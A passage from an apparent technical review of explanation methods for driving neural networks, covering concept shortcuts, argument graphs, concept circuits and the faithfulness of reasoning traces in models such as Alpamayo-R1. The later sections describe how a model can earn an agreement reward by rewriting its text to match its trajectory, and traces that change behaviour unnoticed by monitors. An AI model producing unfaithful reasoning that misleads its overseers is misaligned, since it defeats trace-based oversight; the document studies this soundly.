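Reconstruction forces the network to label different situations differently, but it can still swap the labels "red light" and "pedestrian" in every case. The second task rules out this swap. The three shortcuts it still allows only confuse "pedestrian" with "pedestrian and red light", and both vehicles have to stop in either case.

Concept labels are the most reliable remedy in principle. On BDD-OIA they raised the concept score from 0.394 to 0.605 but lowered the action score by 0.032. They failed for left turns because annotators had marked the relevant concepts as absent in many scenes, and the network learned to mark them as absent too.

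Labelling only some concepts can fail even when the labels logically rule out every shortcut. In one of Marconato and colleagues' tests, models learned digits from sums in which even digits appeared only with even digits and odd only with odd. Labels for the digits 4 and 9 should have been enough to exclude every shortcut, but with these labels alone DeepProbLog's concept score was 0.001. Training had settled on a reading of the digits that fitted less well than the intended one, which was the only perfect fit. Adding the entropy penalty raised the score to 0.88.

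Training on several tasks worked very well with digits. Three kinds of model had concept scores of about 0 when they learned only sums, and at least 0.98 when they learned sums and products together. Using this method for driving would mean collecting or simulating scenes with an ambulance and labelling the correct actions. Engineers would also need to know in advance which concepts their rules fail to tell apart.

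Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, need far fewer labels. They average the network's activations for a few labelled examples of each concept to get a prototype, then score new images by their distance from the prototypes. Suppose the squared distance is 1 to the prototype for "pedestrian" and 3 to the one for "no pedestrian". The pedestrian score is then

e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³) = 0.88

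The model can now hardly mistake a pedestrian who looks like the labelled ones for a red light, even though the rule would allow the mistake. With one labelled example per concept, the method raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 0.04 to 0.96 on the sums with even and odd digits, and from 0.25 to 0.94 on a task with coloured shapes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report significant improvements on BDD-OIA. One example probably helps less there, since two red squares look much more alike than a child at a crossing and a cyclist at night. But engineers can check a handful of labels by hand, which matters for a data set with so many faulty labels.

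Estimating uncertainty is a more modest aim. If the rules can't distinguish a red light from a pedestrian, the network's scores should show that one of them is present but that it's unclear which. DeepProbLog can't express this because it treats the concept probabilities as independent. Scores of 0.5 for each give P(stop) = 0.75, since they leave a 0.25 probability that neither is there. The training loss is then 0.29, while a confident guess has a loss of 0 even if it picks the wrong hazard.

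The entropy penalty is a crude way to counter this overconfidence. It raised the concept score on BDD-OIA from 0.394 to 0.481 without any labels, less than half the gain achieved with labels. It also favours concepts that are present about half the time, which suits balanced data better than rare hazards.

Another option is to train several networks separately and compare their concepts. If some detect a red light and others a pedestrian in the same scene, engineers know that neither result is reliable. This disagreement reveals the problem but doesn't correct the concept, and it won't appear if all the networks learn the same shortcut.

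### When "car accident" means roadworks

A chain from "car accident" to "lane blocked" to "apply brakes" can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that, under the rules, an accident or roadworks blocks the lane, and a car has to brake for a blocked lane. A network trained on correct actions can classify roadworks as a car accident with a score of 0.97 and still brake correctly. The rule is valid and the score is high, but there has been no accident.

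An intervention wouldn't expose the mistake. Setting the "car accident" score to 0 stops the car from braking, which shows that the score led to the action but not what the score detects. Checking whether the score is calibrated would help, but that requires the concept labels that were missing.

To find out what the score detects, engineers need scenes in which each hazard appears alone, labeled by people. They can then tabulate the network's outputs for each hazard. Scenes with several hazards are much less useful. If every pedestrian in the test set crosses in front of a red light, a network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will be right about the red light every time.

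## Chains with several links, built from the layers of a trained network

People wrote the rules for BDD-OIA by hand, and the rules link concepts to actions almost directly. Two kinds of method try to build longer chains from the weights that already link the layers of a trained network. Argument graphs represent neurons as arguments that support or attack one another. To build concept circuits, researchers look for nameable concepts in each layer and trace how they lead to the concepts in the next. Neither method was developed for driving, and the experiments use news articles, photographs, handwritten digits and records of criminal reoffending.

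### The strength of an argument

As in the invented Network A, edges with positive weights are supports and edges with negative weights are attacks. Each argument starts from a base score between 0 and 1. Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, computes the strength of an argument with base score *b* as

strength = S(ln(*b*/(1 − *b*)) + sum of (edge weight × strength of the supporter or attacker))

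where S is the logistic function. Without supporters or attackers, the sum is 0 and the strength equals the base score.

A neuron with a logistic output computes S(bias + sum of (weight × input)). The two formulas agree if *b* = S(bias), so a network of such neurons is exactly equivalent to an argument graph. In the invented Network A, "lane blocked" has a bias of −2 and therefore a base score of 0.12, which the accident and the stopped traffic raise to 0.81.

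Neurons in modern networks often use other functions. Many can output any positive number, and a strength of 7 has no obvious meaning on a scale from rejected (0) to accepted (1). If the graph contains a loop, such as "brake" and "drive on" attacking each other, each strength depends on the other, and the computer has to repeat the calculation until both settle. Potyka proves that the strengths will settle if the largest weight times the largest number of incoming edges is below 4. In an example where this product was 4.2, they eventually alternated between two states. A network that passes information only forwards has no loops, so a single pass is enough.

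Potyka also checked the rule against 14 conditions for a sensible debate, such as that a new attacker never makes an argument stronger. The rule fully meets nearly all of them. But it would meet the same ones if someone shuffled the names of the arguments, so meeting them doesn't show that "lane blocked" is the right name for a neuron.

An exact graph is also too big to read. There are 147,456 edges between two fully connected layers of 384 neurons. A readable explanation requires a smaller graph, which no longer matches the network exactly.

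### What merging and pruning lose

One way to shrink a graph is to merge neurons that behave alike. Suppose one neuron responds to stopped cars in the lane and supports "apply brakes" with a weight of 4, while another responds to parked cars at the kerb and has a weight of 0. "Apply brakes" has a bias of −1. The merged neuron outputs the average of the two and keeps the total weight of 4:

| Scene | Stopped-car neuron | Parked-car neuron | Apply brakes, network | Apply brakes, merged graph |
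|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of car | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Stopped car only | 0.8 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Parked car only | 0 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.65 |

The merged graph is exact as long as the two neurons have the same output. On a busy street their outputs may nearly always match, and testing on such scenes would reveal no error. But when only a parked car is in view, the graph predicts braking (at a threshold of 0.5) and the network does not brake.

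Pruning removes weak edges instead. In another invented network, "apply brakes" has a bias of −3. One strong supporter, "car accident", adds 2 to the sum, and 40 weak supporters add 0.05 each, for another 2 in total. The score is S(1) = 0.73, so the car brakes. If engineers drop every edge that adds less than 0.1, only "car accident" remains and the score falls to S(−1) = 0.27. The cause left in the short chain is real and necessary, but it could not have made the car brake without the 40 weak supporters. Testing those supporters one at a time would not reveal this, because removing any one of them lowers the score by only 0.01.

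The pruned graph's prediction differs from the network's, and running the graph would show the difference. Readers can't see it if the display draws the short chain next to the network's own output of 0.73.

### Deep Argumentative Explanations

Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Argumentative Explanations*, described what they believed was the first use of argumentation to explain neural networks. Their method has three steps:

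1. Choose which neurons, or groups of neurons, can appear in the graph. An influence runs from one to another if the network has a path between them.
2. Turn each influence into a support or an attack, and calculate how strong each argument is.
3. Select the strongest arguments and show them in a form that people can understand.

Their main example sorts news articles into four topics. The graph has the words of the article at the bottom, 20 filters in the middle and the predicted topic at the top. A filter is a unit that responds to a pattern wherever it occurs, in this case short phrases. For the second step, Albini and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output and passes its score back through the network. Leaving out biases, each neuron *j* divides its relevance among the neurons that fed it:

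share of neuron *i* = relevance of *j* × contribution of *i* / sum of all contributions to *j*

A positive share makes the link a support, and a negative share makes it an attack. If *j* has a relevance of 0.6 and receives contributions of 3 and −1, the shares are 0.9 and −0.3. The shares add up to the relevance of *j*, but they can become very large when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, they are 18 and −17.4. A high strength can therefore mean that two influences almost cancelled, so applying one display threshold to the whole graph is risky.

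The graph for one article had 73 arguments, but the display showed only the top three supporters and attackers. The filters had no names, so the researchers represented each one as a cloud of the phrases that activated it most in training articles.

For photographs, Albini and colleagues used VGG16, a network with 1,000 output classes, whose graph could have almost 1.5 million arguments. They included only the pixels, the 512 filters of the last convolutional layer and the predicted class, then displayed eight of the filters. The chain therefore has only two links, from pixels to filters and from filters to class, regardless of how many layers lie between them. They also left out attacks for simplicity, so the chain cannot show what counted against the prediction. An explanation took up to 4.35 seconds to compute on their hardware, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 60 metres in that time.

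A third version, for a small network that predicts whether an offender will reoffend, also marks critical supports. A support is critical if the neuron it feeds would drop to zero or below without it. This test is close to an intervention, but it covers only one link at a time. If either of two supports is enough to keep a neuron active, neither is critical, although removing both would switch the neuron off.

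To test faithfulness, Albini and colleagues looked for pairs of similar inputs with similar outputs, such as an article and a version translated into French and back. The activations in the middle layer still differed by 19% to 41% on average, so faithful explanations of the two inputs should sometimes differ too. When they kept only the pairs whose activations were also similar, the average difference between the argument strengths was 32% to 56% smaller.

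This shows that the explanations follow the network's activations, which is expected because the strengths are calculated from them. The test deletes nothing and doesn't check the direction of a link. Strengths in these graphs have no sign, so relabelling every support as an attack would not change the result.

People found the graphs understandable. In a study with 72 participants, people who saw only the strongest supporter and attacker, and not the article, named the right topic in over 80% of cases. Participants also felt that the graphs gave them more insight into the network than two popular methods that only score the input words. But the network had classified all the articles with more than 95% confidence, and an engineer investigating an unexpected stop would need explanations for cases where the network is less confident.

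### Different groups, different arguments

A neuron that feeds ten others appears as ten arguments in these graphs, one for each link. In *Neural QBAFs*, Sukpanichnant, Rago and colleagues (2022) collected such arguments into one group per neuron, then put neurons into larger groups to make the graph readable. They formed the larger groups in two ways on the same VGG16 network, using LRP both times. The first way put all the neurons of a filter together, as in the earlier work. The second, adapted from a method by Google, grouped neurons by mathematical patterns in their activations, which tends to pick out particular areas of an image.

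The explanations disagreed on a photograph that the network had classified as "diaper". When the groups were filters, the baby was the main support and the diaper attacked the prediction. With the other grouping, the background and the diaper were the main supports and the baby counted for less. In one filter explanation for a picture of a barbell, the weight plates both supported and attacked the prediction. Sukpanichnant and colleagues say more experiments are needed to find out which explanation is more faithful.

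These three pictures show that an argument's sign can depend on how someone drew the groups, but three are too few to show how often this happens. In a driving network, "cyclist" might support braking under one grouping and attack it under another, with no change to the network.

In *SpArX* (2023), Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni compress the network while keeping as much of its structure as possible, then turn the smaller network into an equivalent argument graph. The translation is exact, so any error comes from the compression. This makes the error easier to measure, because engineers can run both networks on the same inputs. They should compare the inner neurons as well as the outputs because, as Ayoobi and colleagues point out, an explanation can match a network's outputs without matching how it computes them. Rago (2024), in *A Little of That Human Touch*, reports that the method was more faithful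 than those it was compared with. Rago works at Imperial College London, as do two of the method's three developers.

Later work focuses on the compression. *ILLC* (2025) compresses the network one layer at a time to preserve its structure better. In *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, Peacock, Mansi and colleagues study how compression affects the explanations derived from the finished graph, such as how much each argument or edge contributed.

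In 2024, Rago knew of no argument graph for transformers. In a transformer, the pieces of an image exchange information in amounts that depend on the image, so a link that supports a neuron in one scene can be almost absent in the next. A single graph with fixed weights cannot describe these changes. This limits the use of argument graphs for driving, where many recent networks are transformers.

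### Names from a language model

*CoE* (Chain-of-Explanation) is designed to explain in writing how an image network reached its answer. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it on ResNet152, using the last layer of each of the network's four stages. Together, these layers have 3,840 channels, each of which is the output of one filter.

The method first names the channels. For each one, it collects 15 image patches that represent what the channel responds to, and GPT-4o describes each patch in three words or short phrases. A smaller language model then removes duplicates, leaving an average of 13 distinct meanings per channel.

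To explain the network's answer for a picture, the method calculates each channel's relevance to that answer and divides it by the highest relevance in the layer. The top channel in every layer therefore scores 1.0, even if no channel in that layer mattered much. The explanation includes only the highest-scoring channels, about three per layer on average, or about 12 of 3,840 channels (0.3%) in total. In the paper's two printed examples, every stated relevance is at least 0.72.

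A language model then picks, for each channel, the meaning that best fits a caption of the picture. A second language model writes the explanation from the chosen meanings, the relevance values, the caption, the correct answer and the network's answer. The relevance values measure how much each channel mattered for the answer, but the second language model produces the account of how one concept led to the next.

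The two examples show how much the caption matters. The network correctly identified a dog in the first picture and mistook a fish, a tench, for a mosquito net in the second. Five channels appear in both explanations, and all five have different names:

| Channel | Name for the dog picture | Name for the fish picture |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, channel 88 | Curved | Smooth |
| Layer 2, channel 94 | Grass | Water |
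| Layer 2, channel 103 | Grass | Fish |
| Layer 2, channel 229 | Black | Fish |
| Layer 3, channel 985 | Green or grass | Fish |

Each name may be right for its picture, because a channel can respond to both grass and water. But a caption describes the picture, and the channel may have responded to something else in it. An explanation with names chosen this way will fit the picture even if it misdescribes the network.

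The choice of patches also affects a channel's label. The explanation of the mistake labels channel 697 in layer 4 "net", with a relevance of 1.0. When Yu and colleagues used a different method to select patches for the same channel, GPT-4o described curtains, fabric, feathers, a fountain and a skull, but did not mention a net.

GPT-4o and human judges graded the explanations for accuracy, completeness and ease of understanding, with up to two points for each:

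| Version | Grade from GPT-4o (of 6) | Grade from people (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing channel descriptions written by people | 3.14 | 2.62 |
| New descriptions, meaning not matched to the caption | 3.25 | 3.34 |
| New descriptions, meaning matched to the caption | 5.06 | 5.04 |

Most of the improvement came from matching the meanings to the caption. The judges could see whether the text fit the picture and the answer, but not what the network had computed, so these grades mainly measure plausibility. A test of faithfulness would set channel 697 to zero and check whether the network still classified the picture as a mosquito net. If it did, "net" would not have been a necessary cause of the mistake.

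### When one unit responds to several things

Yu and colleagues also measure how mixed a channel's meanings are. If *p* is the share of descriptions that use a given meaning, and there are *n* meanings, their score is essentially

mixedness = −(sum of *p* × ln *p*) / ln *n*

The score is 1 if all the meanings are equally common, and it falls as one of them becomes dominant. A channel that responded mainly to blue things, sharks and water, but also to a burger and keypads, scored 0.81. The channel with the curtains and the skull scored 0.95. When people judged which of two channels was more mixed, they agreed with the score 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

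Mixed channels are a serious problem for a chain with several links. If each name is right in 80% of scenes, independently of the others, all four names in a chain are right in only 41%. Listing all of a channel's meanings would be more accurate, but "braked because of brake lights, red signs or autumn leaves" would not help a driver much.

Intervening on a channel doesn't reveal that its name is wrong. If a channel named "brake lights" also responds to red signs, setting it to zero can keep the car from braking at a red sign, which seems to confirm that brake lights caused the braking. Intervention had the same limitation when a network classified roadworks as a car accident.

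### ConceptFlow and its links

*ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of concepts that people have labelled, ordered from simple to abstract. The paper uses two small data sets. In one, a three-layer network classifies handwritten digits as odd or even, with 21 concepts ranging from "vertical stroke" to "digit 7". In the other, a five-layer network separates carnivores from herbivores among ten kinds of animal, with 49 concepts.

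To find out what a filter responds to, the method creates an image of the pattern the filter has learned, blends it with the input picture and runs the result through the network. A component trained together with the network then gives every concept a softmax score.

A link between two concepts depends on how similarly their scores rise and fall across many pictures. For two filters in neighbouring layers, Mu and colleagues rank the pictures by the first filter's score for one concept and by the second filter's score for another, then calculate the rank correlation:

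ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

If both scores rank five pictures in the same order, except that the first two are swapped, ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The method keeps a link if the absolute value of ρ exceeds a threshold and both concepts are among the filters' top few. One resulting chain runs from "vertical stroke" and "curve" to "cornered shape" to "digit 7".

Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so a concept that suppresses another gets the same kind of link as one that supports it. Two scores can also be correlated even if the weight between their filters is zero, because both come from versions of the same picture.

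Mu and colleagues then convert the correlations into "transition probabilities" by dividing each by the total for its starting concept. Correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 become 50%, 33% and 17%. Correlations of 0.09, 0.06 and 0.03 give the same percentages, except for the effect of a tiny constant, so a very weak link can have a transition probability of 50%. Even the digit network has 12,288 pairs of filters in neighbouring layers, so for the diagrams they group similar tables of probabilities and show the average of each group.

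Unlike with the other methods, the researchers tested this one by cutting links. They set the weight between two filters to zero wherever the method had found a link, starting with the highest correlations. On the digits, accuracy fell from 99.6% to about 50%, no better than guessing, when they had cut nearly 30% of the connections this way. For comparison, they also cut connections where the method had found no link, and accuracy was still around 60% after they had cut almost 95% of those.

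This is good evidence that the linked connections matter as a group, but weaker evidence that the few links that would fit into a short explanation matter. Cutting the connections with the highest correlations, which a strict threshold would display, barely reduced accuracy. Mu and colleagues attribute this to other connections that carry similar information. If they are right, a short chain shows one of several routes to the answer, and the network would have given the same answer without it.

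The results on animals are harder to interpret. Accuracy fell to about 40% when Mu and colleagues cut the linked connections and to about 60% when they cut the others. About 60% of the animals belong to one class and 40% to the other, so a broken network that always gives the same answer scores 60% or 40%, depending on the answer. Mu and colleagues consider the damage at 40% particularly severe because the score is worse than guessing, but the difference could be chance. Counting how often each network gave each answer would settle this.

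### Contributions built into the model

*FaCT: Faithful Concept Traces* builds traceable contributions into the model instead of reconstructing links after training. In an invented example, a braking score of 2.0 is by design the sum of concept contributions. A display can list "car accident" at 0.9 and "stopped traffic" at 0.6, then add a line for all other concepts at 0.5. The explanation stays short, and the last line shows how much it omits, which the pruned graph with 40 missing supporters did not.

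Even when the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the braking score, they don't always show what would happen without a concept. Suppose a model computes its braking score as 2 × accident × traffic, with an accident score of 0.8 and a traffic score of 0.5. The braking score is then 0.8. If we treat 2 × traffic as the weight on "car accident", that concept contributes the entire 0.8 and "stopped traffic" contributes nothing. But setting the traffic score to 0 reduces the braking score to 0. When the weights depend on the scene, engineers have to remove a concept and run the model again to find out whether the car would have braked without it.

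## Written chains of causes in driving models that use language

Some driving models generate written explanations of their decisions. A vision-language-action model takes camera images, generates a short text such as "stopped car ahead, therefore slow down", and outputs a trajectory. Researchers call the text a reasoning trace. It can describe a fallen tree or a waving police officer, whereas CW-Net could only score the concepts on its list.

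A trace contains no concept scores. It either mentions the stopped car or doesn't, so engineers have no detection threshold to set and no decision threshold to look for. The model calculates a probability for each word, but that probability depends on phrasing as well as on what is on the road.

In a typical vision-language-action model, unlike in a concept bottleneck, the part that produces the trajectory receives the images and the car's recent motion as well as the written explanation, so the trajectory does not have to follow the explanation.

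### Sentences written after the decision

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues trained a network to give reasons such as "because the light is red". For this they created BDD-X, a set of 6,984 dashcam videos with 26,228 annotations. Online workers imagined they were driving instructors and wrote what each driver was doing and why.

The network has a controller, which predicts acceleration and changes of course, and a generator, which writes the sentence. The controller gives each region of the image an attention weight, and a region with a weight of zero cannot affect its output. The researchers compared three generators. The first used the controller's attention weights, the second had its own weights but incurred a penalty when they differed from the controller's, and the third had its own weights without a penalty. They called sentences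 from the first two generators "introspective explanations" because the controller's internal state shaped them. Sentences from the third were "rationalizations", which justify an action after the fact.

Tying the generator to the controller's attention generally brought its sentences closer to the human ones. The researchers point out that the human sentences are often rationalizations too, because an observer wrote them, not the driver. A closer match is therefore mainly evidence that the generated sentences are plausible. Even with shared attention, the generator can name the wrong cause. If one region contains both a traffic light and a pedestrian, it can name the light when the controller braked for the pedestrian.

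### The chain of causation in Alpamayo-R1

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA model that writes a reasoning trace before it produces the trajectory. A vision-language model receives two seconds of video and the car's recent motion, and writes the trace. A second network then refines random numbers in a few steps into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, one pair for every tenth of a second. At each step it can use the images, the past motion and the trace. The whole process took 99 milliseconds on NVIDIA's hardware, including 70 to write the trace.

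NVIDIA calls the trace a chain of causation. It links causes in the scene to a driving decision from a fixed list, which has seven options for speed, such as "yield", and eight for steering, such as "lane change". The list of possible causes is open-ended.

The labelling method is meant to avoid three faults of earlier data sets: vague advice to be careful, irrelevant causes such as sunny weather, and causes that only became visible after the decision. The labelled moment is usually half a second before the car changes its behaviour. Annotators first list causes visible in the two seconds before that moment. They then watch the next six seconds, choose the decision that fits what the driver did, and write the trace using only the causes they listed. GPT-5 and similar models do most of the labelling, and people check or write about a tenth of the labels. The data set has 700,000 video segments.

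One labelling rule is to record the nearest cause. If a car stops behind another car at a red light, the trace should list the car ahead as the cause, not the light. This keeps traces short, but it leaves out the start of the chain.

The labeller, whether a person or GPT-5, already knows what the driver did when writing a reason for it, so the training traces are rationalizations of human driving by the definition used for BDD-X. A model trained on them learns to write reasons that an observer would accept as good.

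### Rewarding agreement between text and trajectory

NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several outputs for a scene and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. For the first reward, another AI model grades how well the trace matches the labelled trace, from 0 to 5. The second reward is for agreement between the trace and the trajectory. A program translates the trajectory into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate", extracts the intended behaviour from the trace, and gives 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, otherwise 0. The third reward favours safe, smooth trajectories close to the human driver's.

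| Training of a small version | Trajectory error | Grade for the trace | Agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for the trace | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus rewards for trace and agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus all three rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded only the reasoning trace, the written reasons improved a great deal but agreed with the trajectory less often.

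A model can earn the agreement reward, a score of 1, in two ways. Its trajectory can start to follow the text, or its text can start to describe the trajectory it would have produced anyway. The second is possible because the model writes the text from the same images and past motion that shape the trajectory.

### Measured benefits to driving

To measure what the traces contribute, NVIDIA trained models on the same clips with and without them. Each model proposed six trajectories, and the error is the average distance between the closest of these and the human driver's path. For models given route information, the traces reduced the error by 5% on ordinary clips, from 0.834 to 0.794 metres, and by 13% on difficult ones, from 0.994 to 0.868 metres.

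NVIDIA also ran closed-loop tests on 75 difficult scenarios in a simulator. The model with traces left the road in 11% of them, and the model without them in 17%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, but the margins of error were 3 and 2 percentage points, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

These benefits are a good reason to train with traces, but they don't show that the trajectory follows the text. In the BDD-OIA study, training a network to predict reasons improved its actions even though it never used the predicted reasons to choose them. Traces could help in the same way, by training the shared part of the model to detect what matters. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves performance, and point out that functional reasoning need not be faithful.

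### Blurred images and unmentioned pedestrians

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, ran the 10-billion-parameter version of Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 driving clips. Each of the three runs used a different random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices.

First they compared the traces with labels for nearby objects, which were available for 282 runs. Their score for objects is

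entity fidelity = objects both mentioned and present / objects mentioned or relevant

If a trace mentions only the car ahead, and the labels also list a pedestrian and a car in the next lane, the score is 1/3. This score averaged 35.3%. A second score, for whether the trajectory carried out the action in the trace, averaged 49.6%. The paper's headline figure of 42.5% is the mean of the two.

In 94 of the 282 runs, the trace failed to mention a pedestrian labelled as relevant. This label covered any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side, so a trace that left out someone on the pavement behind the car counted as a miss. NVIDIA's labelling rules, however, tell annotators to leave out anything that doesn't affect the decision. The study also found 25 invented objects, which are harder to excuse.

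Mayumu and colleagues also checked whether the trajectory matched the written trace, regardless of what was on the road. The trajectory failed to stop in 37.9% of cases where the stated action was to stop, and failed to slow enough in 31% of cases where it was to slow down. The trajectory always matched when the stated action was to keep the lane or move slightly to one side.

Whether a trace that announces a stop counts as true depends on the threshold for stopping, which the study set at a speed below 0.5 metres per second at the end of the trajectory. A car that brakes from 50 km/h at a comfortable 2 m/s² takes about 7 seconds to stop, but the trajectory covers only about six. A trace announcing that stop would count as false even though the car was braking as announced. Some of the 37.9% may be cases like this, and comparing the car's speed with the human driver's at the same moment would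 help to separate them from real contradictions.

The average agreement over all runs was 0.483, lower than the agreement for any of these actions. The paper lists 78 mismatches, or 26% of the 300 runs, so the average must also count something else as disagreement, perhaps traces in which the keyword search found no action.

In the last experiment, Mayumu and colleagues blurred the front camera images and covered 10% of their area. They sorted the 265 valid results by whether the trace and the trajectory had changed:

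| | Trajectory changed | Trajectory unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace changed** | 221 (83.4%) | 5 (1.9%) |
| **Trace unchanged** | 38 (14.3%) | 1 (0.4%) |

The paper calls the 221 cases faithful and the 38 silent failures, since someone monitoring the traces would not notice that the behaviour had changed. The experiment doesn't justify either name. In 88 of the 100 clips, the trace varied even when only the seed changed. The trajectory also starts from random numbers, and the paper doesn't report how often it changes without any blurring, so many of the changes may be unrelated to the blur.

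The counts also show no sign of a link between trace and trajectory. The trace changed in 226 of the 265 runs and the trajectory in 259. If the two changed independently, both should change in about 221 runs (226 × 259 / 265), and both did change in 221. But only six trajectories stayed the same, so a link would have been almost impossible to detect.

A separate problem is that the paper's formal definition of faithfulness requires the trace to add almost no information about the trajectory once the scene is known. Suppose a car can either wait behind a parked van or pass it, and a model writes "wait" half the time and "pass" the other half, then does what it wrote. Its trace adds one bit, so the model doesn't meet the definition. A model that always passes the van, whatever it writes, does meet the definition.

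The experiments show that these traces are unreliable descriptions of the road and sometimes contradict the trajectory. Both are good reasons for the independent safety checks that Mayumu and colleagues recommend. But they never edited a trace, so they could not measure its influence on the trajectory.

### A critic that checks five links

Foutter and colleagues first compared two versions of NVIDIA's model on 200 scenes, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. An annotator judged whether the two reasoning traces differed and whether each fitted the scene, and the researchers recorded which trajectory was closer to the human driver's. Reinforcement learning often improved the trajectory even when the trace stayed the same or got worse. They conclude that better trajectories do not reliably come with better reasoning. This is weak evidence about faithfulness, because a trace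 like "slow down for the car ahead" is consistent with both good and bad trajectories.

They then defined a chain with five elements:

image → scene description → justification → decision → trajectory

In a strictly faithful model, each element depends only on the one before it. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must turn right, whatever the image contains. Few useful planners could meet this standard with such short text, because "yield, keep lane" doesn't include the distance to the pedestrian, and the planner needs the image to calculate where to stop. A more realistic aim is for the text to determine the kind of manoeuvre and the image to supply the distances.

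Testing by overwriting is hard to build into training, so the researchers trained a critic, Pinocchio, to check the four links in the chain and a fifth from the justification directly to the trajectory. A trace passes only if all five links are consistent. They trained Pinocchio on 40,000 examples labelled by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a trial of 100 traces, Gemini's labels agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87–95% of the traces. On new examples, Pinocchio's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent links) was 0.87.

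The researchers used Pinocchio's verdicts as a reward for a planner of their own and compared it with planners trained on other rewards. All of them trained on drives in the United States. These are the results for about 20,000 scenes in Germany:

| Reward | Trajectory error | Scene description fits image | Trajectory fits justification | All five links consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.12 m | 48.0% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
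| Accurate trajectory | 4.17 m | 51.7% | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Reasoning similar to the labelled trace | 4.28 m | 76.9% | 64.8% | 57.5% |
| Tests with swapped traces | 4.20 m | 55.6% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Accurate trajectory and Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 69.2% | 71.1% | 61.4% |

Pinocchio improved consistency by 18 percentage points over the reward for accuracy alone, but with a slightly larger trajectory error. Its lead over the reward for similar reasoning was only 4 points. Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and graded these results, so the planner trained with Pinocchio was in effect trained to meet its grader's standards.

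Although its reward involved changing the text, the planner trained on swapped traces was hardly more consistent than the planner rewarded for accuracy alone. But the table measures only agreement, so it would not show whether this training made the text more influential.

Finally, the researchers used Gemini to paint hazards such as fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 of the German scenes. Gemini then judged whether the trace and the trajectory responded appropriately, and whether the trace correctly explained the trajectory's response:

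| Planner | Trace responds | Trajectory responds | Both, with the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Rewarded for similar reasoning | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Rewarded for accuracy | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The paper reports that training with Pinocchio made the planner 1.6 times as responsive as Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA's later model. That ratio comes from about five scenes compared with three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The planner's trajectory responded in 21 scenes, but in 16 of those the trace did not give the right reason. None of the planners had trained on artificial images, which may partly explain the low scores.

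Painting in a hazard is a real intervention on the scene, but it can change the text and the trajectory separately, so even a perfect score would not show that one led to the other. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness as they define it, because a model can write consistent traces and still compute its actions in another way.

### Changing the text and nothing else

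Suppose two models both write "stopped car ahead, therefore slow down" and both slow down. Model C bases the manoeuvre on the text, while Model D bases it on the image. Both learned from the same drives, so their texts and trajectories agree equally often. An engineer then replaces the text with "lane clear, keep speed" and leaves the images, past motion and random starting numbers unchanged. Model C keeps its speed, but Model D still slows down. The engineer needed this edit to separate the text's influence from the image's, and could not have done so by measuring agreement, because the stopped car caused both the text and the braking.

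*CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave driving models conflicting texts for the same scene, calling for emergency braking, a turn or strong acceleration. The models produced nearly identical trajectories whenever they also had the images or the car's past motion. Removing the text also changed little, and the paper calls the written reasons "functionally decorative".

Other results suggest that the text has some influence. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) notes that editing a trace moves the trajectory, and introduces a control for how strongly the trace steers it. In the usual form of this technique, the model calculates its output with and without the text, then combines them:

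output = without text + *w* × (with text − without text)

If the model would brake at 1 m/s² without the text and at 2 m/s² with it, *w* = 1.5 gives 2.5 m/s² and *w* = 0.5 gives 1.5 m/s². The paper reports that adjusting the strength improved Alpamayo-1.5's driving in simulation and on a public benchmark. If the trace had no effect on the trajectory, the two outputs would be the same and changing *w* would do nothing.

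The size of the effect probably depends on the model and on what is measured. When Cercola and colleagues swapped traces in Alpamayo-1.5, the planned forward motion changed less than when they altered any other input they tested. The text "lane clear" may not change the plan when a stopped car is in view, but "wait" or "pass" may change it behind a parked van, where the image allows both. Tests that use only text contradicting the image, which is an unusual input, would not detect the effect of text in scenes that allow more than one action.

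A change in the trajectory also doesn't settle whether the text's meaning matters, since any edit may shift the trajectory by a few centimetres. Engineers can compare the shift from an edit that changes the meaning with the shift from one that only rewords the text. If "slow down" and "reduce speed" lead to trajectories as different as "slow down" and "speed up" do, the meaning of the text has no measurable effect. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) combines edits to the text, which test whether the text matters, with a second test of whether an object picked out by the reasoning matters. The second test removes that object from the image and lets the model write a new text and trajectory.

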